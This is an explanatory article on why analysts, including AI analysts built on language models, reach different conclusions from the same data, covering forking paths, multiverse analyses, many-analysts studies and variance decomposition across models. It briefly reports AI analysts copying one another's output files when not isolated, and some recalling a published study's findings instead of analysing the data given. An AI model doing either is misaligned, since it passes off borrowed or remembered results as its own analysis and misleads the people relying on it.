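# How much AI-generated analytic conclusions depend on which model does the analysis

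## Why two analysts can reach different conclusions from the same data

An AI analyst is a language model with tools that carries out a data analysis from the raw data to the written conclusion. AI analysts given the same dataset and the same open question often return different answers. The answers may differ between models, or between two runs of the same model. Human researchers also reach different conclusions from the same data, and statisticians developed most of the vocabulary for describing this by studying human cases, years before AI could do such analyses.

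Mistakes and dishonesty explain some of the disagreement, but much of it remains when analysts are careful and honest, because a dataset and a question seldom determine a single analysis. Analysts still have to decide what to measure, which records to keep, what to adjust for and which test to run, and each of these decisions may have several reasonable answers.

### A worked example

Suppose a chain of shops tries a new layout in its five large branches and leaves its four small branches alone. These invented figures are weekly takings in thousands of pounds.

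| Branch | Layout | Before | After | Change | Change in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | new | 100 | 106 | +6 | +6 |
| B | new | 100 | 107 | +7 | +7 |
| C | new | 100 | 108 | +8 | +8 |
| D | new | 100 | 109 | +9 | +9 |
| E | new | 100 | 70 | −30 | −30 |
| F | old | 20 | 22 | +2 | +10 |
| G | old | 20 | 23 | +3 | +15 |
| H | old | 20 | 24 | +4 | +20 |
| I | old | 20 | 25 | +5 | +25 |

To decide whether the new layout raised takings, an analyst first has to make two choices. One is whether to include branch E, which lost 30% of its takings for no recorded reason. It may have closed for two days, in which case the loss has nothing to do with the layout. But if customers could no longer find anything, excluding the branch would discard the most important evidence in the data. The other choice is whether to compare changes in pounds or in per cent.

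An analyst who drops E and counts in pounds finds that the remaining large branches gained an average of (6 + 7 + 8 + 9) / 4 = 7.5 thousand and the small ones (2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 4 = 3.5 thousand, which puts the new layout ahead by 4.0 thousand. A colleague who also drops E but counts in per cent finds average growth of 7.5% in the large branches and (10 + 15 + 20 + 25) / 4 = 17.5% in the small ones, which puts the new layout behind by 10 points. If either of them keeps E, the average change in the large branches falls to zero, and the layout is behind by 3.5 thousand pounds or 17.5 points. Every large branch started at 100 thousand pounds, so one point there is worth one thousand pounds and all four results can be compared in the same unit.

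Researchers usually judge whether chance could have produced these gaps by the p-value, which is how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur if the layout had no effect. In that case the labels "new" and "old" would be arbitrary and could be reassigned among the branches. Without E, there are 70 ways to label four of the eight branches "new". Only two of the 70 put the groups as far apart as they really were (the actual labelling and the same one with "new" and "old" swapped), so p = 2/70, or about 0.03. That is below the customary threshold of 0.05, so researchers would call the result statistically significant. The count is the same whether the gap is measured in pounds or in per cent.

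| Branch E | Changes compared in | Estimated effect per large branch (£000 a week) | p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dropped | pounds | +4.0 | 0.03 | layout raises takings |
| dropped | per cent | −10.0 | 0.03 | layout lowers takings |
| kept | pounds | −3.5 | 1.00 | no detectable effect |
| kept | per cent | −17.5 | 0.02 | layout lowers takings |

The same eight branches yield two significant results with opposite signs. Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about what the large branches would have done without the new layout. An analyst who compares pounds assumes that they would have gained the same sum as the small branches, while one who compares percentages assumes that they would have grown at the same rate. Many statisticians would lean towards percentages here, since large shops' figures tend to change by large sums, but the table cannot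 show which assumption is right. An analyst could also reasonably decline to answer, because the chain gave the layout only to large branches.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) call an analytic choice with two or more defensible options a fork, and one complete path through the forks a specification. The shop example has two forks and four specifications. Ten forks with two options each would give 1,024 specifications.

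The estimand is the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate. In *What Is Your Estimand?*, Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021) ask researchers to define it without reference to any statistical model. For the shops, it could be the average change in weekly takings that the layout caused in the branches that received it. An analyst who drops E because of a suspected recording fault is still trying to estimate that quantity. One who drops E to learn about a typical branch has changed the estimand, so any disagreement with a colleague who kept E is partly about which question to answer.

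Sampling error comes from having these particular branches and weeks and no others. The analyst who found +4.0 would report a standard error, the usual measure of sampling error, of about 0.9, and the one who found −10.0 would report about 3.3. Neither standard error reflects the 14 thousand pounds between the two estimates. In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld and colleagues (2024) describe how 164 research teams tested the same hypotheses on the same data. They call the spread of estimates across analysts who use the same data a nonstandard error. Suppose ten analysts study the shops, and four of them report +4.0, one −3.5, four −10.0 and one −17.5. The interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and the 75th percentile, is then 14.0. More data would not necessarily reduce this spread. Ten times as many branches with the same pattern would cut the standard errors to about a third but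 leave the two main groups of estimates as far apart as before.

### Forks without fishing

P-hacking means running many tests and reporting the one with the best p-value. An analyst who tried all four specifications on the shops and published only the +4.0 would be p-hacking. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the same damage can occur without p-hacking.

Let T be a test statistic, y the data and φ the full set of analytic choices. A researcher who fixes φ before seeing the data computes T(y; φ), and the p-value is valid. A p-hacker computes T(y; φ) for many different φ and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken think most researchers do something in between, computing a single test, T(y; φ(y)), in which the choices depend on the data. For example, an analyst notices the collapse of branch E, drops it as an obvious anomaly and runs one test. If E had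 gained 30%, the same analyst might have kept it as the success story of the trial. Running only one test doesn't make the p-value valid, because a p-value describes how a procedure would behave across all the datasets that chance could have produced, and on some of those datasets this analyst would have run a different test.

Gelman and Loken illustrate this with two studies of the menstrual cycle that appeared in the same psychology journal in the same year. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all other days. Durante's group compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Each team could cite earlier work for its windows, and each found a statistically significant result using its own. Gelman and Loken accept that neither team searched for a comparison that would give a significant result. Each step looks to the researchers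 like the only sensible one given the data, so they don't experience it as a choice. The problem is worst when effects are small and measurements are noisy. With a large effect and good data, most analyses reach the same conclusion.

The argument rests on what researchers would have done with other data, which nobody can observe. It also explains only part of the problem with the shops. If every analyst there had registered a plan in advance, each p-value would be valid on its own terms, but the conclusions would still conflict.

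### Sampling analysts or listing choices

A many-analysts study, one of two established ways to reveal the different choices analysts can make, gives independent analysts the same data and question and records how much their results differ. Such studies are labour-intensive. Gao and Xiao estimate that Menkveld's project took roughly 27 person-years.

The alternative needs only one team. In a multiverse analysis the team lists the defensible options at each fork, runs all the combinations, or a large set of them, and reports the spread. Steegen and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, introduced the method by reanalysing the study by Durante's group. One published result, from 275 women, was that fertility went with lower religiosity among single women and higher religiosity among women in relationships, with p = 0.012. Steegen and colleagues found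 five arbitrary steps in the preparation of the data:

- which days count as fertile (five options)
- how to predict the next period (two)
- who counts as single (three)
- whether to exclude women with irregular cycles (three)
- whether to exclude women unsure of their dates (two)

That makes 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, 60 of which are internally inconsistent. Seven of the remaining 120 gave a significant result.

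The follow-up study of 502 women was less clear-cut, with 88 of 210 combinations reaching significance for religiosity. The layout of the results showed that much of the variation depended on how the analysis classified women who answered "dating or involved with only one partner". When it counted them as being in a relationship, the effect mostly disappeared. A better question in the next survey would remove the need for that choice.

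Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) developed a similar method in *Specification Curve*. They include every specification that fits the theory, is expected to be statistically valid and does not duplicate another, then plot the estimates in order of size above a chart of the choices behind each. Their main example is a paper reporting that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Five decisions produced 1,728 specifications, with estimates ranging from one fewer death to twelve more. By their count, 37 of these specifications upheld the published finding. They also test all the specifications together by shuffling the names among the hurricanes many times, as with the shop labels, and rerunning every specification on each shuffled dataset.

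A multiverse analysis covers only the choices that somebody thought to list, and deciding what to list is itself a judgement. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman (2026), in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, describe two teams that ran specification curves on the same three datasets about teenagers and digital technology. One team concluded that any link with well-being was small, while the other found a substantial negative link for girls and social media. Lists drawn up in advance also miss small decisions. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a study of how AI analysts make analytic choices, reports that about a third of 1,120 items recovered from one large set of AI analyses fell outside a fixed taxonomy of choices. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses*, a 2025 tutorial, proposes a hybrid in which many people supply the options for one multiverse, which should lengthen the list but cannot make it complete.

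Readers can also mistake the share of specifications that support a conclusion for the probability that it is true. Three of the four estimates for the shops are negative, but that does not mean the layout is 75% likely to do harm. Adding more variants of the percentage comparison would raise the share of negative estimates without adding any evidence.

Many-analysts studies don't use the list, but their results depend on the habits of whoever takes part. If everyone who analysed the shops had learned to work in percentages, the +4.0 would never appear and the verdict would look more solid than it is. Analysts may favour a path because it is right or because a textbook recommends it, and we can't tell which from the counts. Participants may also pursue different estimands without noticing. In a reanalysis of one well-known project cited by Rohrer and colleagues, keeping only the analyses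 that plausibly shared an estimand greatly reduced the spread of results. A multiverse that mixes estimands has the same problem.

### What an AI analyst does

The experiments with AI analysts borrow both designs. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), for example, the AI analyst started from a prompt that gave a hypothesis, the location of the data and the estimand, which the researchers fixed so that they could compare effect sizes directly. It had a running Python session, a command line and a file editor. It repeatedly wrote down a plan, called a tool, read the output and decided on the next step. Typically it looked through the files and any documentation, cleaned the records, built the variables, fitted a statistical model, repaired code that failed and drafted a report. The researchers stopped each run after 250 messages or 60 minutes. The output was a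 script, a narrative report, an estimate with its p-value, and a statement of whether the data supported the hypothesis.

Analysts make choices throughout an analysis, many of them in code. For example, a line of code that deletes every row with a missing value is a choice that can affect the conclusion, whether or not the report mentions it.

The choice of model and chance are among the things that can change the conclusion. Training leaves different models with different tendencies in choosing measures and regressions. Chance enters because a language model produces text by drawing each small piece from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are, and Bertran and colleagues set it at 1.0 to add variety. An early draw that leads the model to check for outliers can affect the rest of the analysis. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), in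 which models wrote their analysis code in a single attempt, found that output differed even between executions with the same settings.

An AI analyst's conclusions can also depend on its instructions and its harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, files, budget and standing instructions. The instructions may include a persona, meaning a stated belief or attitude towards the hypothesis. The harness can affect conclusions for reasons unrelated to statistics. In trial runs without isolation, Gao and Xiao's AI analysts found and copied one another's output files, which would have made supposedly independent analysts agree.

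The last factor is the data. If all nine branches had started with the same takings, measuring the change in pounds or in percentages would have given the same sign, and the choice between them would have been harmless. Two models that consistently make different choices can therefore agree on one dataset and contradict each other on another. A model's familiarity with the data can also matter. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some AI analysts recalled a famous study's published findings from their training instead of analysing the file they were given.

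With an AI analyst, an experimenter can hold three of the four factors fixed, vary the fourth, and repeat the analysis a few hundred times. Most of this is impossible with human analysts, because they can't repeat an analysis with no memory of the first attempt. Running two models once each is much less informative, because a difference between their answers could come from the models or from random variation between runs.

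## What studies of human analysts found about the sources of disagreement

Most organisers of many-analysts studies with human teams look for the sources of disagreement by recording each team's choices, skills and opinions and checking which of these correlate with the results. A few restrict the teams' choices in stages to see whether the results become more similar.

*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn and colleagues, 2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams* (Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, 2020) asked 70 teams nine yes-or-no questions about brain activity in 108 people making risky decisions. Menkveld and colleagues recruited 164 finance teams to test six hypotheses about trading in a futures market. *Observing many researchers using the same data and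 hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. *Same data, different analysts* (Gould, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recruited 174 teams for two questions in ecology: whether blue tit chicks grow less when they have more siblings, and whether grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. Researchers have since given versions of the finance and immigration tasks to AI analysts.

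Organisers of such projects may prefer questions on which they expect analysts to disagree, which would make research look less robust than it is. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026) therefore drew a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. At least five researchers independently reanalysed the original data for one claim from each study.

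| Question | Analysts | How much the results differed |
|---|---|---|
| Red cards and skin colour | 29 teams | 20 teams found a significant bias against darker-skinned players, 9 did not |
| Brain activity | 70 teams | on the average question, a fifth of the teams contradicted the majority |
| Futures trading | 164 teams | nonstandard errors were about as large as standard errors |
| Immigration and social policy | 73 teams | 25% of estimates were significantly negative, 17% significantly positive, 58% neither |
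| Blue tits and eucalyptus | 174 teams | blue tits: mostly negative, from large effects to none; eucalyptus: mostly weak, a third significant in one direction or the other |
| 100 published claims | 457 researchers | 74% of 504 reanalyses upheld the claim, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, 2% found the opposite |

The projects measured their results in different ways, so the rows don't form a ranking. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (2024) found only three many-analysts studies in the social sciences with comparable effect sizes and standard errors for every analyst. It excluded the brain-imaging project because that project's main outcome was yes or no, and the immigration project because each team reported several results for one hypothesis.

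### Questions with several readings

Two teams can both answer a question correctly and still disagree if they interpret it differently. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) argued in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* that this had happened in the red-card project. They identified four interpretations of the research question, according to *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a 2025 many-analysts study in epidemiology.

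Suppose, for example, that darker-skinned players more often play in positions where fouls are common. A team that compares all players will then find a gap that comes partly from position, while a team that compares defenders only with defenders estimates how referees treat otherwise similar players. Both are reasonable ways to answer a question about skin colour and red cards, but they have different estimands. Auspurg and Brüderl did the reanalysis mentioned earlier, in which the spread of results shrank once the estimands matched.

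In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) raised a similar objection to the immigration project, arguing that it would have been remarkable if the results had not varied. The data contained six measures of policy support, covering areas from jobs to housing, and at least two measures of immigration. Some models compared countries, and others followed countries over time. If immigration lowered support for unemployment benefits but left support for pensions unchanged, two teams could get different results and both be right.

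In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) agreed that researchers should specify hypotheses more carefully, but they had set out to imitate a common situation in the social sciences, where a researcher starts with a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. This is a fair defence of the design, though it leaves open how much of the spread in results came from disagreement about what to estimate.

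Later evidence suggests that precise questions reduce disagreement only somewhat, and so that vague questions are not its main cause. Aczel and colleagues could not test the effect of ambiguity in a controlled way, but their analysts started from a specific published claim with a stated direction. Every reanalyst agreed with the original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 claims.

They also compared experiments with observational studies. All reanalysts upheld the claim in 47% of the 36 experimental studies, against 27% of the 64 observational ones. Experimenters settle much of the question in advance by deciding which groups to create and compare, but experiments also tend to have fewer variables and cleaner data, so the clearer question doesn't explain all of the difference. Even among the experiments, at least one reanalyst did not uphold the claim in about half of the studies.

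### Data preparation

Much of the work in an analysis comes before any statistical test, and published papers seldom describe all of it. Huntington-Klein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Hidden Researcher Decisions in Applied Microeconomics*, had seven researchers independently replicate each of two published economics results. No two replicators of the same result had the same sample size. The standard deviation of their estimates was three to four times their average reported standard error, and for one result the estimates differed in sign.

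That project found large differences in data preparation but could not isolate their effect, because the replicators also chose different models. Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, report a larger project that restricted researchers' choices in stages. Each of 146 teams estimated the effect of the same policy three times. In the first round, the teams had few constraints, and the interquartile range of their estimates was 3.1 percentage points. In the second, the organisers prescribed a research design, and the range rose to 4.0 points, largely because some teams did not follow the design. In the third, the organisers also supplied cleaned data, and the range fell to 2.4 points.

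Cleaned data cut the spread by 40% compared with the second round, which makes data preparation one of the few sources of disagreement with a clear measured effect. The drop was less than a quarter compared with the first round, however. Teams with the same file and design could still choose different control variables and regressions. All the teams also took the rounds in the same order, so practice may explain part of the change.

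The interquartile range of sample sizes in this project fell from about 295,000 in the first round to about 29,000 in the second, yet the estimates did not converge in that round. Analysts can use samples of similar size and still disagree about which people to include or who belongs in the treated group.

The effect of data preparation is less clear in brain imaging. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* notes that no two of the 70 teams preprocessed the scans in the same way. But the organisers also offered a preprocessed version, and Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues detected no significant difference in verdicts between teams that used it and teams that did their own preprocessing. One possible reason is that preparing imaging data mostly means removing noise and the effects of movement, whereas preparing economic data often includes deciding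 who counts as employed or as eligible for a policy, which comes close to choosing the estimand.

### Measures and statistical models

The organisers of the immigration project recorded teams' measurement and modelling choices in the most detail. They identified 166 decisions behind the 1,261 submitted models, such as whether to measure immigration as the share of immigrants in the population or as the yearly change in that share. No two models were identical. They then tried to predict the results from the 107 decisions that at least three teams had made.

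Later papers often simplify the result. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, for example, cites Breznau and colleagues as finding that 95% of the variability was due to non-identifiable decisions. In the original study, 95.2% is the share of variance across all 1,253 numerical estimates that the regression left unexplained. Identified design choices explained 2.6%, and the researchers' own characteristics explained at most 1.2%.

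Part of the variation in this total lies within single teams, as Engzell pointed out. The teams submitted 17.5 models each on average, because most ran a separate model for each of the six policy questions and each measure of immigration. For the differences between teams, which are what matter for disagreement among analysts, the unexplained share was 82.4%. For the teams' written conclusions, it was 80.1%. The recorded factors therefore explained a little under a fifth of the disagreement between teams, which is several times more than the headline figure suggests but still not much.

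Choices can matter even when the regression leaves differences between results unexplained. The same code run on the same data gives the same estimate (apart from a few methods that use random numbers), so the differences must come from choices or mistakes. The regression measures how well a list of choices, taken mostly one at a time, predicts the result, which works badly when choices matter in combination. In the shop example, dropping branch E changes the verdict for an analyst who counts in pounds but not for one who counts in per cent.

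Breznau and colleagues looked for combinations of decisions, but 107 decisions make 5,565 possible pairs, and with only 71 teams they could include very few at once without fitting noise. They also simulated 2,304 models from 23 decisions they set themselves, and those decisions still explained only about 16% of the variance. A more recent simulation of the same project, cited in Borjas and Breznau's *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026), found that no single choice explained much, but combinations of choices explained much of the meaningful variation. The variation that the 2022 paper's title calls a "hidden universe" probably went unexplained in large part because the method could test so few combinations.

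Individual analytic choices have also predicted little about results in other fields. The ecology teams differed widely in which variables they included and how they accounted for grouping in the data, such as the resemblance between chicks from the same nest. Gould and colleagues found that neither choice was strongly related to how far a team's result lay from the average. In the brain-imaging project, the software package and the method of correcting for multiple tests were both associated with the teams' verdicts, but each accounted for only a few per cent of the variation.

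Some choices follow local custom. In the epidemiology study, only two analysts used a log-binomial regression model to estimate relative risks, and both worked at the same institute. Counting them as two independent choices of that model would overstate its support.

### Skill and error

Most of the projects looked for evidence that good analysts agree and weaker ones produce the spread in results, but did not find it. Silberzahn and colleagues reported that expertise did not readily explain the differences over red cards, and Breznau and colleagues found no significant association between the teams' methodological or topical expertise and their results. In ecology, analyses far from the average were no more likely than others to receive poor peer reviews. Aczel and colleagues found no pattern by self-rated statistical expertise. If anything, analyses that their peer evaluators rated medium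 quality upheld the original claims slightly more often than those rated high quality.

These tests compare fairly competent people with very competent ones, so the results don't show how a beginner would have done. In the immigration project, 83% of the participants had taught data analysis, and most of the analysts who worked with Aczel and colleagues rated themselves near the expert end of the scale.

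Other studies have linked skill or research quality to closer agreement. Menkveld and colleagues found smaller nonstandard errors among research that was more reproducible or that peers rated more highly. A reanalysis of the red-card data, cited in the epidemiology study, found that analysts whose peers had more confidence in them got more similar results. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a 2025 study of another brain-imaging technique, reports a link with experience in its title. Skill probably narrows the spread somewhat, but highly skilled analysts still disagree substantially.

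Feedback narrowed the disagreement more visibly. The finance teams first submitted results on their own, then revised them after written comments from reviewers, and later saw the five highest-rated papers. By the final stage, dispersion had fallen by about half. Some teams may have corrected mistakes and others may have copied a respected paper, but the fall in dispersion can't distinguish between the two. Participants also underestimated how much their results would differ, so an analyst's confidence is a poor guide to how much other analysts' results will vary.

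Errors also contribute to disagreement. Breznau and colleagues checked each immigration team's code, and some teams' results and conclusions changed after the organisers found coding mistakes or models that did not match the stated intention. In a companion paper, *The reliability of replications* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2025), 85 teams tried to reproduce the numbers of an existing study, a task that leaves almost no room for judgement. Teams with the original code matched the direction and significance of the results 95.7% of the time, and matched the numbers to the second decimal place 76.9% of the time. For teams with only a written description, the rates were 89.3% and 48.1%. Some of the apparent analytic disagreement in the larger projects must therefore come from such errors.

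### Small effects and opposite verdicts

Breznau and colleagues described the variation in their results as massive, but Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, considered the same estimates remarkably similar. For 90 per cent of the estimates, a one-unit increase in immigration was associated with a change in public support of between −0.037 and +0.037 standard deviations. The conventional benchmark for a "small" effect is more than five times as large.

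The disagreement comes from judging results by their statistical significance. The survey covered tens of thousands of people, so even a tiny estimate can be significant. If one team reported a significant −0.02 and another a significant +0.02, their verdicts would be counted as contradictory, although both had found that immigration made very little difference. Engzell adds that the study whose numbers the teams had first reproduced had mostly failed to support the hypothesis, so a cluster of results around zero could count as a successful replication.

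Mathur and colleagues also removed the estimated sampling error, which left 90% of the underlying effects within ±0.014. This second range may be too narrow, because meta-analytic methods usually treat each estimate as if it came from a separate sample, but all the teams used the same surveys. Two analysts who run the same model on the same data get the same number, however large its standard error. Sampling error therefore can't explain as much of the difference between teams as it could between separate surveys. The objection based on the raw estimates doesn't depend on this adjustment, and it seems right.

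In *Reply to Mathur et al*, Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023) conceded that they should have paid more attention to effect sizes, but pointed out that the teams in their study had themselves judged by significance. A team's support for the hypothesis correlated at 0.55 with the number of its models that gave significant results in the predicted direction. Although the estimates may have been close together, a newspaper reader or a minister would have received three different answers from the teams: of their 89 conclusions, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 held that the data could not test it.

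In the brain-scan study, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues similarly found that teams gave different yes-or-no answers even when their intermediate statistical maps of the brain were highly correlated. When an answer depends on a threshold, a small numerical difference can reverse it.

Some many-analysts studies, however, have found substantial differences in the effects themselves. Aczel and colleagues compared effect sizes in units of Cohen's *d*, which for two groups is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original effect, and 57% came within 0.20, which is conventionally a small effect. The other 43% differed from the original by more than that. In ecology, Gould and colleagues also found substantial heterogeneity in effects, including several eucalyptus results far from zero.

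In the random sample, unlike in the immigration project, the estimates differed a good deal but 74% of the reanalyses still reached the original conclusion. The median original effect was 0.43, large enough for an estimate to shift somewhat without crossing zero. Where the true effect is close to zero, as it probably is for immigration and social policy, even a small shift in the estimate can change the conclusion.

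Auspurg and Brüderl (2024) argue more broadly, in *Toward a more credible assessment of the credibility of science*, that some recent many-analysts studies give too negative a picture of science because they fail to identify the source of the variation, lack the incentives of ordinary research or skip a proper meta-analysis. The point about incentives has some force, because the organisers of the immigration project guaranteed authorship to every participant who finished, whatever the result. This removed the temptation to chase a striking finding but also some of the usual reasons for care. The random sample of published studies answers part of the criticism, since nobody picked those questions for their ambiguity. But most claims had only five reanalyses, and the analysts had seen the original paper, which could have drawn them towards its method or prompted them to try something new.

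### Prior belief

The early projects suggested that what analysts expect or hope to find has little effect on their results. Silberzahn and colleagues reported that prior beliefs about referees did not readily explain the teams' results. Breznau and colleagues asked participants about their attitudes to immigration and whether they thought the hypothesis was true, and found that neither was significantly associated with the estimates or the conclusions.

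Borjas and Breznau (one of the organisers of the original project) reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They classed 31 of the 71 teams as pro-immigration and nine as anti-immigration, based on whether participants had said before the analysis began that immigration laws should be more relaxed or tougher. The average estimated effect of immigration on support for social policies was +0.014 among the pro-immigration teams and −0.019 among the anti-immigration teams, a gap of 0.033. The gap grew to 0.085 (p = 0.008) when they adjusted for the researchers' disciplines, experience and team size. This larger gap is equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the adjusted estimates, but it is still less than half a "small" effect by the benchmark that Mathur and colleagues use.

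Borjas and Breznau traced much of the gap to five decisions:

- whether to combine the policy questions into one index
- whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow
- whether to use a multilevel model for countries and years
- whether to include all the available countries
- whether to include the 2016 survey

The teams used 58 combinations of these. Borjas and Breznau calculated the average estimate each combination produced and found that differences in the teams' choice of combination accounted for 68% of the gap between the two camps (54% with another measure of a team's views). Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest.

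The 68% may be too high. If only one team used a combination, its average is that team's own result, so the choice will seem to explain the result perfectly. With 58 combinations and 71 teams, this must have happened fairly often.

They also explain why the 2022 analysis missed the effect. Its main regression included both the teams' beliefs and their modelling choices. If beliefs affect results through those choices, holding the choices constant hides the effect. Suppose analysts who like the new shop layout tend to drop branch E. Comparing only analysts who dropped E would then show no influence of their opinion of the layout, even though that opinion had shaped the results. The logic is sound, but it doesn't explain why Breznau and colleagues also found no significant simple correlation between attitudes and estimates.

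Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, disputed the result on that ground among others. They reproduced the published numbers but argue that the way Borjas and Breznau coded academic disciplines effectively removed 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the ideology hypothesis. If a team is the only member of its category, adjusting for that category completely absorbs the team's result, which then no longer contributes to the comparison. The effect of ideology was no longer significant with a different coding, and it also disappeared when they used the outcome measure and weights of the 2022 paper. According to a passage quoted in the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, 81 of 84 specifications showed no significant effect, and the other three were Borjas and Breznau's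 preferred specification and two close variants of it.

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that the claim of a coding error is false and that nothing in the critique calls for a correction. Of the 883 specifications in their original paper, 88.2% showed a significant effect at the looser threshold of 0.10. The two pairs of researchers each ran many specifications on the results of the same 71 teams and reached opposite conclusions, mainly because they disagreed about which specifications to include.

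The evidence for an effect of political belief in this project is weak. The raw gap is small and becomes large only after an adjustment whose details are disputed, and one of the two groups compared has nine teams. Borjas and Breznau call their analysis exploratory. They note that some participants may have hidden anti-immigration views, which would make a real effect harder to detect. Even if the association is real, it doesn't show that anyone deliberately searched for a particular result. The teams had submitted their analysis plans before running their models, although they had already worked with part of the same survey data.

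The incentive to publish positive findings may matter more. Aczel and colleagues found that reanalyses tended to produce smaller effects than the original analyses, with the median falling from 0.43 to 0.35 and the mean from 0.73 to 0.49. The original authors may have leaned toward larger effects because positive findings are easier to publish, but the reanalysts may have leaned the other way. Aczel and colleagues leave both explanations open.

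None of these studies could randomly assign beliefs or incentives to researchers, so an apparent effect of belief may be due to training, discipline or something else correlated with belief.

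## How to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the data

Experimenters control which prompts and datasets each AI model receives, so they can use a fully crossed design, in which they give every model every combination of prompt and dataset and run each one several times. Any difference between two models' averages then comes from the models, chance, or both, since the prompts and data were the same.

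Bertran and colleagues tested every combination of four models, five prompts and three datasets, using the same harness for all 4,946 runs. The datasets were the red-card data, a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and a long series of US election surveys. About 30 usable runs remained for each combination after exclusions. Other experiments cover fewer combinations. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) compared two AI analysts under three prompts, with 20 runs of each, on only the immigration data.

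### Between models and between runs

Let Y be the verdict of one run, 1 if it supports the hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't, and let M be the model. The law of total variance splits the variance of Y into two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | M)] + Var(E[Y | M])

E[Var(Y | M)] is the run-to-run variance, averaged over the models. Var(E[Y | M]) is the between-model variance, which is the variance of the models' average verdicts. The two add up exactly to the total variance of Y, whatever the distribution of the data.

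Suppose four hypothetical models test the same hypothesis on the same dataset, each enough times that we know how often it supports the hypothesis. If a model supports the hypothesis in a fraction p of its runs, the variance of its yes-or-no verdict between runs is p(1 − p).

| Model | Support rate | Run-to-run variance | Squared distance from the mean rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
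| B | 60% | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| C | 40% | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| D | 20% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Average | 50% | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The total variance is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, and 20% of it comes from differences between models. Statisticians call this share the intraclass correlation, because it is also the correlation between two runs of the same randomly chosen model.

One run of A and one run of D disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the 20% does not mean that the choice of model hardly matters. This probability differs for other pairs of verdicts.

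| Two verdicts | How often they disagree |
|---|---|
| two runs of A, or two runs of D | 32% |
| two runs of B, or two runs of C | 48% |
| one run each of two different models, chosen at random | 53% |
| one run of A and one run of D | 68% |
| the majority of nine runs of A and the majority of nine runs of D | 96% |

Which figure matters depends on the user's situation. Someone with a single report from an unknown model needs the total variance. Here it is 0.25, the highest possible for a yes-or-no verdict, so the report predicts what another report would conclude no better than a coin toss. Knowing which model wrote it removes only 20% of that variance. Someone choosing between A and D, or trying to understand why their reports conflict, needs the 68% rate at which the two models disagree. Someone who plans to stay with one model needs the rate at which a rerun would contradict the original,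 which is 32% or 48% depending on the model.

Averaging nine runs cuts the run-to-run variance from 0.20 to about 0.02 but leaves the between-model variance at 0.05, so the share of variance due to differences between models rises from 20% to 69%. When users work with different models, their conclusions will therefore disagree more consistently if each user averages repeated runs than if each runs the analysis once.

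The model can also account for a large share of the variance when the estimates differ little. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave ten years of trading data for a large US stock fund to 150 AI analysts, each running on Claude Sonnet or Claude Opus. The choice of model accounted for 45% of the variance in estimates of how the quoted gap between buying and selling prices had changed, but only 9% for trading volume. Yet all 150 analysts found that the price gap had narrowed, and the interquartile range of their estimates was 0.43 percentage points a year. For volume it was 10.7 points, with many estimates on either side of zero. The 45% mostly reflects whether an analyst ran the regression on logarithms, which Gao and Xiao regard as a difference in units more than in economic substance. For the other three questions with a reported figure, the model's share was 13%,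 2% and 7%.

### Adding prompts and datasets

A crossed experiment allows a finer split. A random-effects model for it writes each result as a sum:

result = μ + M + P + D + MP + MD + PD + MPD + e

Here μ is the overall average. M is how far a model's results lie from that average across all prompts and datasets, and P and D are the same for a prompt and a dataset. The double letters are interactions. MP is large if some models react to a prompt that leaves others unmoved, and MD is large if models differ on one dataset and agree on another. PD captures prompts that matter more on some data, and MPD is whatever is peculiar to one full combination. The last term, e, is what still differs between runs of the same combination. The method treats each term as a random draw with mean zero and a variance of its own. If the draws are independent, the variances add up to the total, and standard software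 can estimate them all. (For yes-or-no verdicts, researchers usually apply the sum to the log-odds of support, because rates can't go below 0 or above 100%.)

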